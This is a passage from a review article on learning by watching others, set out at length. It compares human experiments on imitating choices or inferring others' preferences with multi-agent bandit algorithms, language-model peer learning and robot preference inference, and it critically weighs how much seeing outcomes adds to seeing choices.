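Even seeing both choices and rewards could mislead a player, because each player's rewards depended on their own past choices. If someone who always picks A tries B once and gets 90, an observer might conclude that B is better. But after ten choices of B in a row, the share of A would fall to 50%, and B would give only 50. A teammate's outcome is good evidence about an option only if the option would give the observer the same reward.

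People also reacted to the others' choices themselves. Tomlin and colleagues found that the insula, a region deep in the brain, was more active the more a player's choice differed from the rest of the group's. This activity predicted whether the player would then switch to the group's choice. When everyone switches to match the others, their choices are no longer independent evidence, as in an information cascade.

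### Do outcomes help more when the teammate chooses badly?

*Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning* (Kang, Moisa and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler task, in which one picture gave a reward 70% of the time and another 30%. Thirty participants watched a "demonstrator" choose between the pictures. The demonstrators were computer simulations, but the participants believed they were people who had taken part in an earlier study. A good demonstrator picked the better picture 70–90% of the time, and a bad one half the time.

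In each round, the participant predicted the demonstrator's choice, saw the actual choice, and then saw either its outcome or a scrambled image. The participant then chose for themselves without seeing the result, so they could learn only from watching the demonstrator.

People chose the better picture more often after watching a good demonstrator than a bad one, and this difference was larger when they saw only the demonstrator's choices (p = 0.03). So seeing outcomes helped more with a bad demonstrator, which makes sense because people can learn which picture is better from a good demonstrator's choices alone, but not from random choices. Seeing outcomes did not clearly improve people's predictions of what the demonstrator would choose next.

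Each person took part twice. On one visit, Kang and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the top of the frontal lobe. On the other visit, they stimulated the crown of the head as a control.

| Demonstrator | What people saw | What they could learn from | Effect of stimulation on their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Choices only | The choices | Fewer good choices |
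| Good | Choices and outcomes | Either | None detected |
| Bad | Choices only | Nothing | None detected |
| Bad | Choices and outcomes | The outcomes | None detected |

In the first row, stimulation cut the odds of a good choice by about 30%, so someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 62% of the time. Stimulation also seemed to make people worse at predicting the good demonstrator when they saw only choices, but the evidence was weak. It had no detectable effect on how people learned from their own payoffs.

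Kang and colleagues conclude that the region matters specifically for learning from choices. Their experiment provides better evidence that the region matters for this kind of learning than that its role is specific to it. A clear effect in one condition and none in another doesn't show that the conditions differ, and when the researchers tested for such differences directly, they found no significant ones.

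In the best-fitting model, people learn how predictable a demonstrator is and learn faster from the choices of a predictable one. This works well in the experiment because the good demonstrators were the predictable ones. A demonstrator who nearly always picks the worse option would be just as predictable, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Copying or inferring?

An observer who likes the same things as a teammate will make much the same choices whether they copy the teammate or work out why it chose what it did. To tell these strategies apart, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had people watch agents with different tastes.

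The 43 participants first learned which foods each of two agents liked. One agent's tastes were similar to the participant's and the other's were nearly opposite. The participants then watched each agent choose between two of three slot machines at a time. Every machine gave out the same three foods but with different probabilities, and the participants never saw which food came out. They watched 100 choices by each agent and made 50 of their own, one of which would decide what food they ate. The agents were simulated learners, but the participants thought they were watching real people on video.

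This reverses the usual problem of inferring preferences. The observer already knows what the agent likes and uses its choices to infer what the machines give out. An observer who simply copied an agent with opposite tastes would get their own least favorite food.

Participants did well with both agents. Collette and colleagues ranked the machines by each participant's and each agent's own preferences, then compared how often participants and agents chose the machine at each rank. The correlation was 0.7 for the similar agent and 0.6 for the opposite one. Participants picked their best machine about equally often with both agents, but with the opposite agent they picked the worst machine more often and the middle one less often.

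Copying could also handle opposite tastes if the copier learned how often the agent picks each machine and then reversed the order. Collette and colleagues gave their imitation model this ability, but it still described almost every participant less well than a model of inverse inference, mainly because of the middle machine.

Suppose the agent's choices give the three machines scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Reversing these gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the middle machine stays halfway between the others. But a person who likes their second-favorite food almost as much as their favorite should value a machine that mostly gives out that food almost as highly as the best one, while someone who can't stand that food should avoid the machine. Participants varied widely in how often they picked the middle machine, and the inference model captured this much better than reversing the scores did.

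The comparison somewhat favors the inference model, because the researchers had to approximate what the machines give out rather than calculate it exactly. Whenever the agent picked a machine, the model shifted its estimate of what that machine gives out towards the agent's favorite foods, and it shifted its estimate for the rejected machine away from them. The researchers let the size of these shifts vary from person to person. Collette and colleagues note that the sizes can also reflect how much a person likes each food, so some of the better fit may come from this flexibility. But the inference model also did better than a model in which the observer learns only how the agent ranks the machines.

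New combinations of machines would be a stronger test. Someone who knows what each machine gives out can compare two machines that the agent never had to choose between, but knowing only how often the agent picked each one isn't enough, because that depends on what else was on offer.

Brain scans also suggested that participants were making inferences. Activity in a more forward part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked how good the chosen machine was for the agent, even when the agent's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. Participants with a stronger signal for the agent with opposite tastes also tended to make better choices for themselves.

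### Do other people's choices act like rewards?

People may not make inferences from others' choices when they can learn from their own payoffs. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), participants chose between two symbols and saw whether they won or lost a point. Between these choices, they saw another player choose between the same symbols, with a question mark in place of the outcome. A computer made the other player's choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time for a skilled player and 20% for an unskilled one.

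Najar and colleagues compared three ways in which a choice of A by the other player might affect the observer:

- Decision biasing makes the observer more likely to pick A next time, but doesn't change how good the observer thinks A is.
- Model-based imitation uses inverse inference to estimate how much the other player values each symbol, and lets this estimate influence the observer's choices.
- Value shaping raises the observer's own value for A directly, as if the observer had received a small reward.

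Value shaping follows the rule

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(1 − Q(A)),

where Q(A) is the observer's current value for A and α sets the strength of the effect. If Q(A) is 0.4 and α is 0.1, seeing one choice of A raises the value to 0.46, and seeing a second raises it to 0.51.

Value shaping described people's behaviour best in two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, when the other player was skilled. It also best fit data from 302 people in an earlier study, where it was the best model for an estimated 53% of them. The researchers ruled out decision biasing because the effect of seeing a choice lasted for more than one of the observer's own choices. Value shaping and inverse inference can both produce a lasting effect, so the case for value shaping depends on how closely each model fits the data.

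When the other player was unskilled, a model without social learning fitted best. But the unskilled player's choices still had some influence on people. In the second experiment, each person saw only one kind of player. Compared with learning alone, watching a skilled player raised the share of correct choices by 5 percentage points, and watching an unskilled one lowered it by 4.

Observers seemed to use their own experience to judge the other player. A version of value shaping best explained the first two experiments. In it, the observer trusts the other player more after each choice that matches what the observer already thinks is best. An observer who has payoffs of their own can detect a predictable player who is usually wrong this way, but the difference in skill has to be large. In the data from 302 people, one player was right about 84% of the time and the other a little over 60%,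 but observers copied the better player more only if they had also seen the players' intelligence test scores.

People also gave more weight to their own outcomes than to the other player's choices, even when the other player was doing better. This could be a bias, but it is also reasonable to trust a payoff more than a choice that may not have paid off.

The apparent conflict with Collette and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tasks. Najar and colleagues suggest that people infer the reasons for others' choices when they have nothing else to learn from, as in the slot-machine task, or when researchers ask them to predict those choices. In this experiment, participants could also learn from their own payoffs. Everyone wanted points, so inferring others' preferences would have added little to copying their choices.

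### Wanting an option or believing that it pays

The formula for value shaping describes only how a number changes, so it is compatible with two readings. Seeing others choose a symbol may make people value the symbol itself, or it may just convince them that the symbol is more likely to win points. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that Najar and colleagues' experiments can't rule out the second reading, because the participants always knew that the symbols led to money.

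One way to separate these explanations is to make the payoff worthless and see whether people still want the symbol. In a similar test, rats that had learned to associate a visual cue with food would press a lever just to see the cue, even after researchers had made the food unappealing by pairing it with sickness. In Najar and colleagues' task, researchers could announce that neither symbol will pay out from now on and see which one people choose. They could also tell people exactly what each symbol pays. If others' choices are only evidence about payoffs, they should then have no effect on what people choose.

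Rigoli considers studies of children the best evidence that people really do adopt others' goals. In one study, plastic discs did not at first motivate children aged three to five to do better at a task. After seeing other children receive discs, they performed better when they could earn discs themselves, although nobody had ever given them anything else in connection with the discs. This is more convincing than the symbol experiments, but the children may still have guessed that the discs were useful because other children were getting them.

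The answer matters for inferring teammates' preferences. A teammate who picks A only because they infer from its popularity that it leads to good outcomes will stop picking it once they learn that it doesn't.

### Learning from people with different rewards

People's tastes often partly overlap. A restaurant popular with others is probably decent but may not be your favourite. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues studied this situation with groups of four in *Flexible integration of social information despite interindividual differences in reward*. Each person had 14 clicks per round to search a grid for high rewards. Neighbouring squares had similar rewards, and areas that were good for one person tended to be good for the others, but the best square differed from person to person. In group rounds, people saw both where the others clicked and what those clicks earned.

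The analysis covers 128 people in a first experiment and 132 in a second, which alternated between group rounds and solo rounds. People earned more in group rounds. They searched closer to squares where others had just earned a lot, and the higher the reward, the more often they clicked the same square or one next to it. The increase was larger for neighbouring squares, so people weren't just copying.

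In the best-fitting model, people treat others' payoffs as less reliable evidence about their own rewards. If someone else earns a lot on a square, they raise their estimates for that square and those around it, but by less than if they had earned the payoff themselves. Participants discounted others' payoffs more than was ideal. In simulations of an evolving population, the extra uncertainty agents attached to others' payoffs settled at about 3.2, while for people in the first experiment it averaged 12.6. In that experiment, participants who relied more on others also earned more.

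In solo rounds, people saw nothing about the others, so this experiment measures the combined benefit of seeing choices and outcomes. If people had seen only the others' clicks, they couldn't have told a lucky find from a failed attempt until somebody returned to the same area.

### Whom do people choose to watch?

In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025), participants watched two simulated partners play 30 rounds each with three options, which gave a reward 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. They then chose one partner to learn from and played 60 rounds alongside it, seeing its choices and outcomes but not their own outcomes.

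Both partners followed the Boltzmann rule, one with a choice precision of 20 and the other with 1.5. Once they knew the rewards, the first would pick the best option 99% of the time and the second 46% of the time. The researchers expected people to prefer the second, more erratic partner, because it tries everything and observers who can see outcomes can learn from its mistakes without making them themselves.

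Most people preferred the reliable partner to the erratic one. In a pilot study, 13 of 20 people did, 5 preferred the erratic partner, and 2 had no preference. A preregistered main study with 55 people confirmed the pattern. Further analysis suggested that people mainly chose partners that performed well. A partner's predictability mattered less, and the amount of new information it gathered had no clear effect.

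People learned from both the partner's choices and its outcomes, but the outcomes affected their own choices about twice as much (1.63 versus 0.83 in log-odds). Those who preferred the reliable partner relied more on its choices. These figures come from exploratory analyses of people who could always see the outcomes, so they don't show how well the same people would have done without seeing them.

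Someone who saw only choices and wanted to copy the best option would be even safer watching a reliable partner. But someone who wanted to know how much better one option is than another would learn more from the erratic partner, whose choices of worse options reveal the size of the difference.

### Inferring how much someone cares about others

Sometimes people can see the payoffs of another person's choices but not that person's motives. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), one person repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another person, who predicted each choice before seeing it. All payoffs were random numbers from 1 to 5.

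Suppose the chooser can either give both people 3 points or take 4 and leave the other person 1, and they choose 3 each. They may care about the other person's points, or they may just dislike being ahead. A second choice can separate these motives. If the options are 3 points each, or 2 for the chooser and 5 for the other person, someone who cares enough about the other person's points may give up a point of their own, while someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to.

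Stanley and colleagues compared people's predictions with a model that starts from a range of possible motives and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice. The model predicted people's judgments better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sort people into fixed types such as "selfish" or "generous". This held whether people were predicting programmed choosers or one another.

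However, people's starting assumptions were partly wrong. They correctly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves, and choosers weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as the other person's. But they expected choosers to dislike being behind more than being ahead, when choosers actually disliked being ahead more. An observer's conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions when the observer has seen only a few choices.

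### Which experiments isolate the effect of outcomes?

| Experiment | What people saw of others | What the main comparison varied |
|---|---|---|
| Nedic and colleagues | Choices, rewards, both or neither | What people saw |
| Kang and colleagues | Choices, with or without outcomes | What people saw, the demonstrator's skill and brain stimulation |
| Collette and colleagues | Choices only | The agent's tastes |
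| Najar and colleagues | Choices only, or nothing | The other player's skill |
| Witt and colleagues | Choices and outcomes, or nothing | Whether people saw others at all |
| Morishita and colleagues | Choices and outcomes | How erratic the partner was |
| Stanley and colleagues | Choices and the payoffs on offer | The chooser's motives |

Only the first two experiments directly compare seeing choices alone with seeing choices and outcomes. The others can only suggest what outcomes add, because each either always hid outcomes or always showed them with the choices. In the burger-stacking study, the person saw every outcome and only the robot missed some. Comparing results across experiments doesn't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes either. Morishita and colleagues' participants saw outcomes and picked the best of three options 71% of the time, but their partners, options and number of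 rounds all differed from those in the experiments that hid outcomes.

The two direct comparisons suggest that more information isn't always better. In Kang and colleagues' task, where an option's reward was fixed and the same for everyone, seeing outcomes helped most when the choices were uninformative. In Nedic and colleagues' tasks, where payoffs depended on each player's history, seeing others' rewards could hurt performance. Neither experiment included a demonstrator who reliably picked the worse option. Outcomes would probably help most in that case, because an observer with no payoffs of their own would otherwise have no way of knowing that the demonstrator was wrong.

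## How much does richer feedback add for artificial agents?

Researchers can control exactly what each artificial agent sees of the others. The natural benchmark is full sharing, where an agent sees its neighbours' choices and their outcomes. If each option has the same average reward for everyone, a neighbour's reward is as informative as the agent's own.

### When a neighbour's payoff counts as one's own

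*Lean From Thy Neighbor* uses ordinary UCB, except that the agent pools all the payoffs it sees, whoever received them. In the first section, a UCB agent picked B 33 times in a row because it had tried B only ten times. If the agent had already seen a neighbour make those 33 tries and get the same average payoff, it could have skipped them and avoided 6.6 in regret.

If b agents all see one another and all use this method, each agent's regret over T rounds with K options is of order K log T / b. The total regret of ten agents is therefore about the same as that of one agent learning alone. Even a central planner could not improve on this by more than a constant factor, because b agents gather only b times as many payoffs as one agent.

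The agent gains only if its neighbours explore. A neighbour who always picks the same option helps very little. But if even one neighbour keeps trying options at random, with a probability that falls more slowly than K log t / t, the agent's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent keeps choosing.

The free rider described earlier also kept its regret below a fixed limit, by copying a UCB teammate without seeing any payoffs. These theorems don't show which limit is lower. But an agent that sees outcomes has the advantage that its neighbour doesn't have to choose well. A neighbour who mostly picks the worst option but sometimes experiments would mislead a free rider, while still providing useful information to an agent that can see the payoffs.

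If an adversary can change the rewards in every round, simply pooling the neighbours' payoffs brings no improvement. The method for this case requires each neighbour's choice probabilities from the previous round, as well as their choices and outcomes. If the neighbours explore enough, regret over T rounds with K options then falls from order √(KT log K) towards √(T log K), a reduction of up to a factor of five when K is 25.

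### Watching only some of the time

In *Heterogeneous Stochastic Interactions for Multiple Agents in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2019), each agent sees its neighbours' choices and payoffs with some probability p, called its sociability. In one simulation, an agent with p = 0.5 and three neighbours had lower regret when those neighbours never watched anyone than when they always did. Neighbours who learn alone have to explore more, so they produce more payoffs from little-known options.

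They propose to rank agents by the score

√(average p of the neighbours) / (1 + own p),

where a lower score predicts lower regret. An agent that always watches neighbours who watch half the time scores 0.35. An agent that watches half the time, with neighbours who always watch, scores 0.67. The theorem behind this ranking is less informative than it looks, because the agents' algorithm already includes the score in its margin for uncertainty. The better evidence is that the ranking also held in simulations.

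An agent may also be penalised for watching. In Madhushani and Leonard (2020), *A Dynamic Observation Strategy for Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, an agent loses a fixed amount each time it observes a neighbour. If that amount is 0.01, an agent that always watches three neighbours loses 30 over 1,000 rounds, and one that watches them at random half the time loses 15. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed agent watches only after a round in which it explored, meaning that it picked an option other than the one with the best average so far. Such rounds become rare, so its total loss, including the reward lost to worse options, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

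This shows that the agent can limit how much it loses by watching others, but not that it gains more than it loses. A UCB agent that never watches anyone also has regret of order log T, and the theorem's upper bound doesn't fall as the number of neighbours rises.

### Why a choice alone carries less

A teammate's choice doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it was. Suppose there are two options, A and B. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A teammate tries both once, then picks the one that paid more, or tosses a coin if they paid the same. If it picks A, an observer who sees only that choice can't tell whether A paid more or the two tied.

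| What the observer sees | Probability that A is better | After the observer's own try of B pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the teammate picked A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A paid 1 and B paid 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| A and B paid the same | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Almost half of such choices are decided by a coin toss. An observer with no experience of its own would do equally well by copying the choice or by seeing the payoffs. But seeing the payoffs helps once the observer has a payoff of its own to weigh against the choice. If it sees only the choice, its own payoff and the teammate's choice cancel out as evidence, and it can't tell whether to follow the teammate or its own experience.

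A choice can still be more informative than a single payoff. Seeing A yield a payoff of 1 once raises the probability that A is better to 0.6, while seeing A chosen once by an experienced teammate who picks the better option 73% of the time raises it to 0.73. A choice is therefore more informative when the teammate already knows more, and least informative when the teammate knows as little as the observer.

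Choices can even replace outcomes if a team agrees on a code beforehand, as in the simulation by Xu and colleagues described earlier.

### Actions, outcomes or beliefs

Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, compared several levels of feedback in one simulated task. Two agents repeatedly chose among the same options, starting with random beliefs about what each would pay. Neither knew more than the other at the start. In different versions, an agent could learn from its partner in one of these ways:

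- It saw the partner's choices and outcomes, and learned from each payoff as if it were its own.
- It saw only the choices, and raised its estimate for the chosen option towards the highest possible payoff.
- It saw only the outcomes, and explored more when the partner earned much more than the agent thought possible.
- It shared beliefs with the partner, so that both adopted the average of their estimates.

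The rule for choices alone has the same form as the value-shaping rule from the experiments with people.

In the main test, with 50 options, agents that saw both choices and outcomes did better than lone agents throughout. Seeing just choices helped only when agents explored little, because their choices then reflected what they believed. When agents explored a lot, those that saw just choices did worse than lone agents, because each random try by one agent looked like a recommendation to the other. Seeing just outcomes helped only when payoffs were not very noisy. Otherwise, a partner's lucky payoff could set off a pointless search.

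The loss from choices alone may come partly from the rule, which treats every choice as if it had earned the highest possible payoff, however unreliable the partner is. An observer that knew how often its partner explored could give the partner's choices less weight.

Sharing beliefs was not always best, although a belief sums up everything an agent has seen. Agents that shared beliefs did better than lone agents at first but worse later. They soon agreed on the same options, and if both had given up on the best one, neither tried it again. Letting them also see each other's choices and outcomes made little difference. Agents that shared beliefs did better than agents that saw each other's choices and outcomes when there were many options, similar payoffs or little time, because ending the search early then helped.

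Park and Puranam also ran a version in which every agent saw the payoff of every option in every round. The advantage of having a partner then disappeared within a few rounds. In this task, a partner therefore helps mainly by providing information about options the agent would not have tried itself, rather than more payoffs from options it already knows.

### Language models that can watch their peers

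*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from watching one another. Ten copies of the same model each played a bandit problem with 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option's average reward was the same for all ten agents and never changed, and each agent tried to maximise only its own reward. In the social version, an agent could look at one peer per round before choosing, and saw which option that peer had picked in the previous round and the reward it had received.

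Looking at a peer was not free. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round (the units of text that a language model produces), and it had to use them both to decide whom to watch and to choose an option. An agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing. The table shows how the social groups compared with groups of the same model that could not watch one another:

| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
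|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Each model was tested on only eight versions of the problem, so the differences in total reward could all be due to chance. GPT-OSS had the only fall in reward per token that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No model showed signs of a large benefit, and GPT-OSS, which earned the most alone, probably did worse with others.

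The information itself was useful, since a simple algorithm called "Hierarchical UCB" did better with it on the same problems. The algorithm first uses UCB to choose a source, either itself or a peer, favoring sources that have given high payoffs or that it has rarely consulted. If it picks a peer, it adds that peer's last option and payoff to its own record. It then uses UCB on the combined record to choose an option. By round 100, its regret was 0.11 per pull, compared with 0.25 for UCB without peers, and over the whole game it earned about 26 more than UCB without peers. The advantage persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but weakened when they changed every 10.

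When a GPT-OSS agent used an option it had learned about from a peer, that option was better than anything it had found alone in 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, so copying bad options does not explain the language models' failure. But the group soon used far fewer different options than a group of solo agents. Copying helped each agent at the time but left fewer agents looking for something better. The search narrowed even though agents could see a peer's payoff, unlike in an information cascade, where people copy because they can't see outcomes.

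Qwen's social agents also used so many tokens that they completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately, treating solo and social groups alike:

- They reserved half the tokens for choosing an option. Qwen's social agents then completed a choice about 20 percentage points more often.
- On a random 15% of occasions, they prevented agents from watching and made them pick an option they had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's social agents then used a wider range of options.

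Neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups under the same rules. The agents apparently also had trouble weighing what they saw against what they had found themselves. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

In a second experiment, larger models wrote and revised "skill files" (instructions for solving a task). An agent could copy a peer's file and see its score on the training examples. With GPT-OSS-120B, groups that could copy used about a third fewer tokens for learning, but at equal token use they were no more accurate than solo groups. GLM-5.3-Flash improved sooner with copying, but solo groups had nearly caught up by the end.

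Timing mattered more than the amount of copying. When GLM agents had to copy exactly four times, their final accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher if the copies were spread over the whole run than if all four were made in the first ten rounds. Agents that copied early often got the file everyone had started with, because their peers had not yet improved it. The range of ideas narrowed here too. In the GPT-OSS groups that could copy, all five final files usually descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five separate ones in solo groups.

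These comparisons add choices and outcomes at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of outcomes. Jha and colleagues came closer with a hand-written rule that mixes exploring, observing and repeating good options. In a bandit problem with a continuous range of options, this rule earned 0.33 more per round when it was given its peers' choices and payoffs. They also tested it with choices alone, but they only plot those results and don't report the size of the difference.

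Another of their tests shows how such a comparison can mislead. Agents solved scheduling problems using one of eight written procedures. At first, only the social agents could get better procedures, by copying them from peers, and they did better than the solo agents. Most of that advantage disappeared once solo agents could choose from the same eight procedures, so it had come from access to the procedures rather than from what the peers' behaviour revealed about them.

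### Actions combined with explicit feedback

A robot can also learn a person's preferences by asking for feedback on its own behaviour. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined this explicit feedback with implicit evidence from the person's actions. A robot passed ingredients to a person who assembled pizzas. Both knew which ingredients the pizza needed, but only the person knew their own working preferences, such as whether the cheese should go on before the sauce or how many ingredients could be on the table at once. The robot represented these preferences as eight numerical weights.

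The method treats both kinds of evidence as choices under the Boltzmann rule. When the person adds cheese, the robot infers that adding cheese was probably better than the person's other options. When the person presses a button to approve of the robot's action, the robot infers that this action was probably better than its alternatives. A disapproving press means only that one of the alternatives would have been better, so if there were four possible actions, three would remain candidates instead of the one that approval picks out.

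The method can combine the two kinds of evidence because it assumes that the same weights explain how the person works and how they want the robot to work. This assumption would fail for someone who keeps their own space tidy but doesn't mind a messy robot.

Candon and colleagues simulated 100 people making ten pizzas each, at each of three levels of choice precision. They also tested the robot with 21 real people, who each chose a preference from a list and made three pizzas. The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true weights.

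| Evidence | Error in simulation | Error with real people | Share of robot actions that would conflict with the real person's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Button presses only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The simulated people pressed a button after every action and always pressed the right one. But at the lowest precision, the robot assumed that these presses were almost random, which raised the error for button presses alone to 0.44. At the two higher precisions, that error averaged about 0.16, and using both kinds of evidence still reduced the error to less than 0.09.

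With real people the differences were small, and the overall test fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Adding button presses to the person's actions slightly improved the estimated weights, but the robot's predicted behaviour conflicted with the person's preferences slightly more often. The evidence is stronger that actions alone did about as well as both together. People may not press buttons often while they are busy making a pizza, but each step they take provides evidence about their preferences.

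### Feedback about each teammate or about the whole group

Richer feedback can also mean more detail about where a payoff came from. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a consulting firm that wants to use records of past projects to form new teams. The firm can't experiment, so it has to infer from the records who works well with whom. It wants a Nash stable arrangement, in which nobody would gain by leaving one team for another.

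Agent-level feedback shows how much each consultant got out of working with each colleague, while coalition-level feedback shows only each consultant's total. If a consultant's total from working with two colleagues was 0.8, the two may have contributed 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.9 and −0.1. More records of the same three people would not settle this, but a record of the consultant working with only one of the two would show how much each contributed.

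Cohen proves that more records cannot always make up for this loss of detail. With agent-level feedback, the records must include every team size that could result from one person switching teams, starting from some stable arrangement. If even one size is missing, then in some cases no method can guarantee an arrangement where everyone would gain less than 0.5 by switching, on a scale where each consultant values each colleague between −1 and 1. With coalition-level feedback, even if the records cover all these sizes, in some cases someone could still gain at least 0.05.

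The firm can overcome this if its past teams were varied enough to separate each colleague's contribution. The possible gain from switching then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, as in Cohen's theorem for agent-level feedback. Halving it takes about four times as many records in both cases.

Cohen also claims that covering the right team sizes is enough with agent-level feedback, but this condition seems too weak as stated. The records could include teams of every size but none with two particular consultants together, and then they would contain no information about how well those two get on. Cohen's own margins of uncertainty shrink only as two people share more teams. Records of randomly formed teams avoid this problem, and Cohen reports good results in simulations with them.

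### A single witness

In some tasks, agents need to observe very little to cooperate. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studied learning agents that choose their partners and play social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by exploiting its partner but all do better if everyone cooperates. When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, cooperation collapsed, especially in large populations, where an agent rarely meets the same partner twice. Letting just one other agent watch each game was enough to sustain cooperation in populations of various sizes.

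Hidden outcomes are less of a problem here than in a bandit task. If the agents know the game's payoff table, a witness who sees both moves also knows both payoffs. The witness needs to learn how a possible partner behaves, and the moves show this directly.

### The gains side by side

| Study | Task | What the extra feedback was | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lean From Thy Neighbor* | Bandit with b agents who all see one another | Others' choices and outcomes | Limit on each agent's regret | Lower by a factor of b |
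| Xu and colleagues | Team search for the best combinations | Others' actions, with an agreed code | Rounds needed | 1,300,000 → 85,000 |
| Park and Puranam | Bandit with two learners | Partner's choices | Average payoff | Higher with little exploration, lower with a lot |
| Park and Puranam | Same | Partner's choices and outcomes | Average payoff | Higher |
| Jha and colleagues, UCB | Bandit with 25 options | One peer's choice and outcome per round | Regret per pull at round 100 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
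| Jha and colleagues, language models | Same | Same | Total reward | +1.5%, +4.0% and −20.7%, none significant |
| Candon and colleagues, simulation | Making pizzas | Button presses added to the person's actions | Error in preferences | 0.24 → 0.15 |
| Candon and colleagues, real people | Same | Same | Error in preferences | 0.91 → 0.85, not clearly different |
| Cohen | Forming teams from past records | Value of each colleague instead of a total | Possible gain from switching teams | Can approach zero with less varied records |
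| Leung and colleagues | Social dilemmas | One witness per game | Cooperation | Collapses → lasts |

The sizes of these gains can't be compared across tasks because the gains are in different quantities. One is a fall from 0.25 to 0.11 in reward lost per pull, and another is a fall from 0.24 to 0.15 in the error of eight preference weights. The two rows for Candon and colleagues differ in the number of pizzas made as well as in whether the people were real, since the simulated people made ten and the real people made three.

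Two of these studies, by Park and Puranam and by Jha and colleagues, tested choices with and without outcomes in the same task, but Jha and colleagues don't say how much the outcomes added. In Park and Puranam's simulation, seeing a partner's choices helped reliably only when the outcomes were also visible. Otherwise, the help depended on how much the partner explored.
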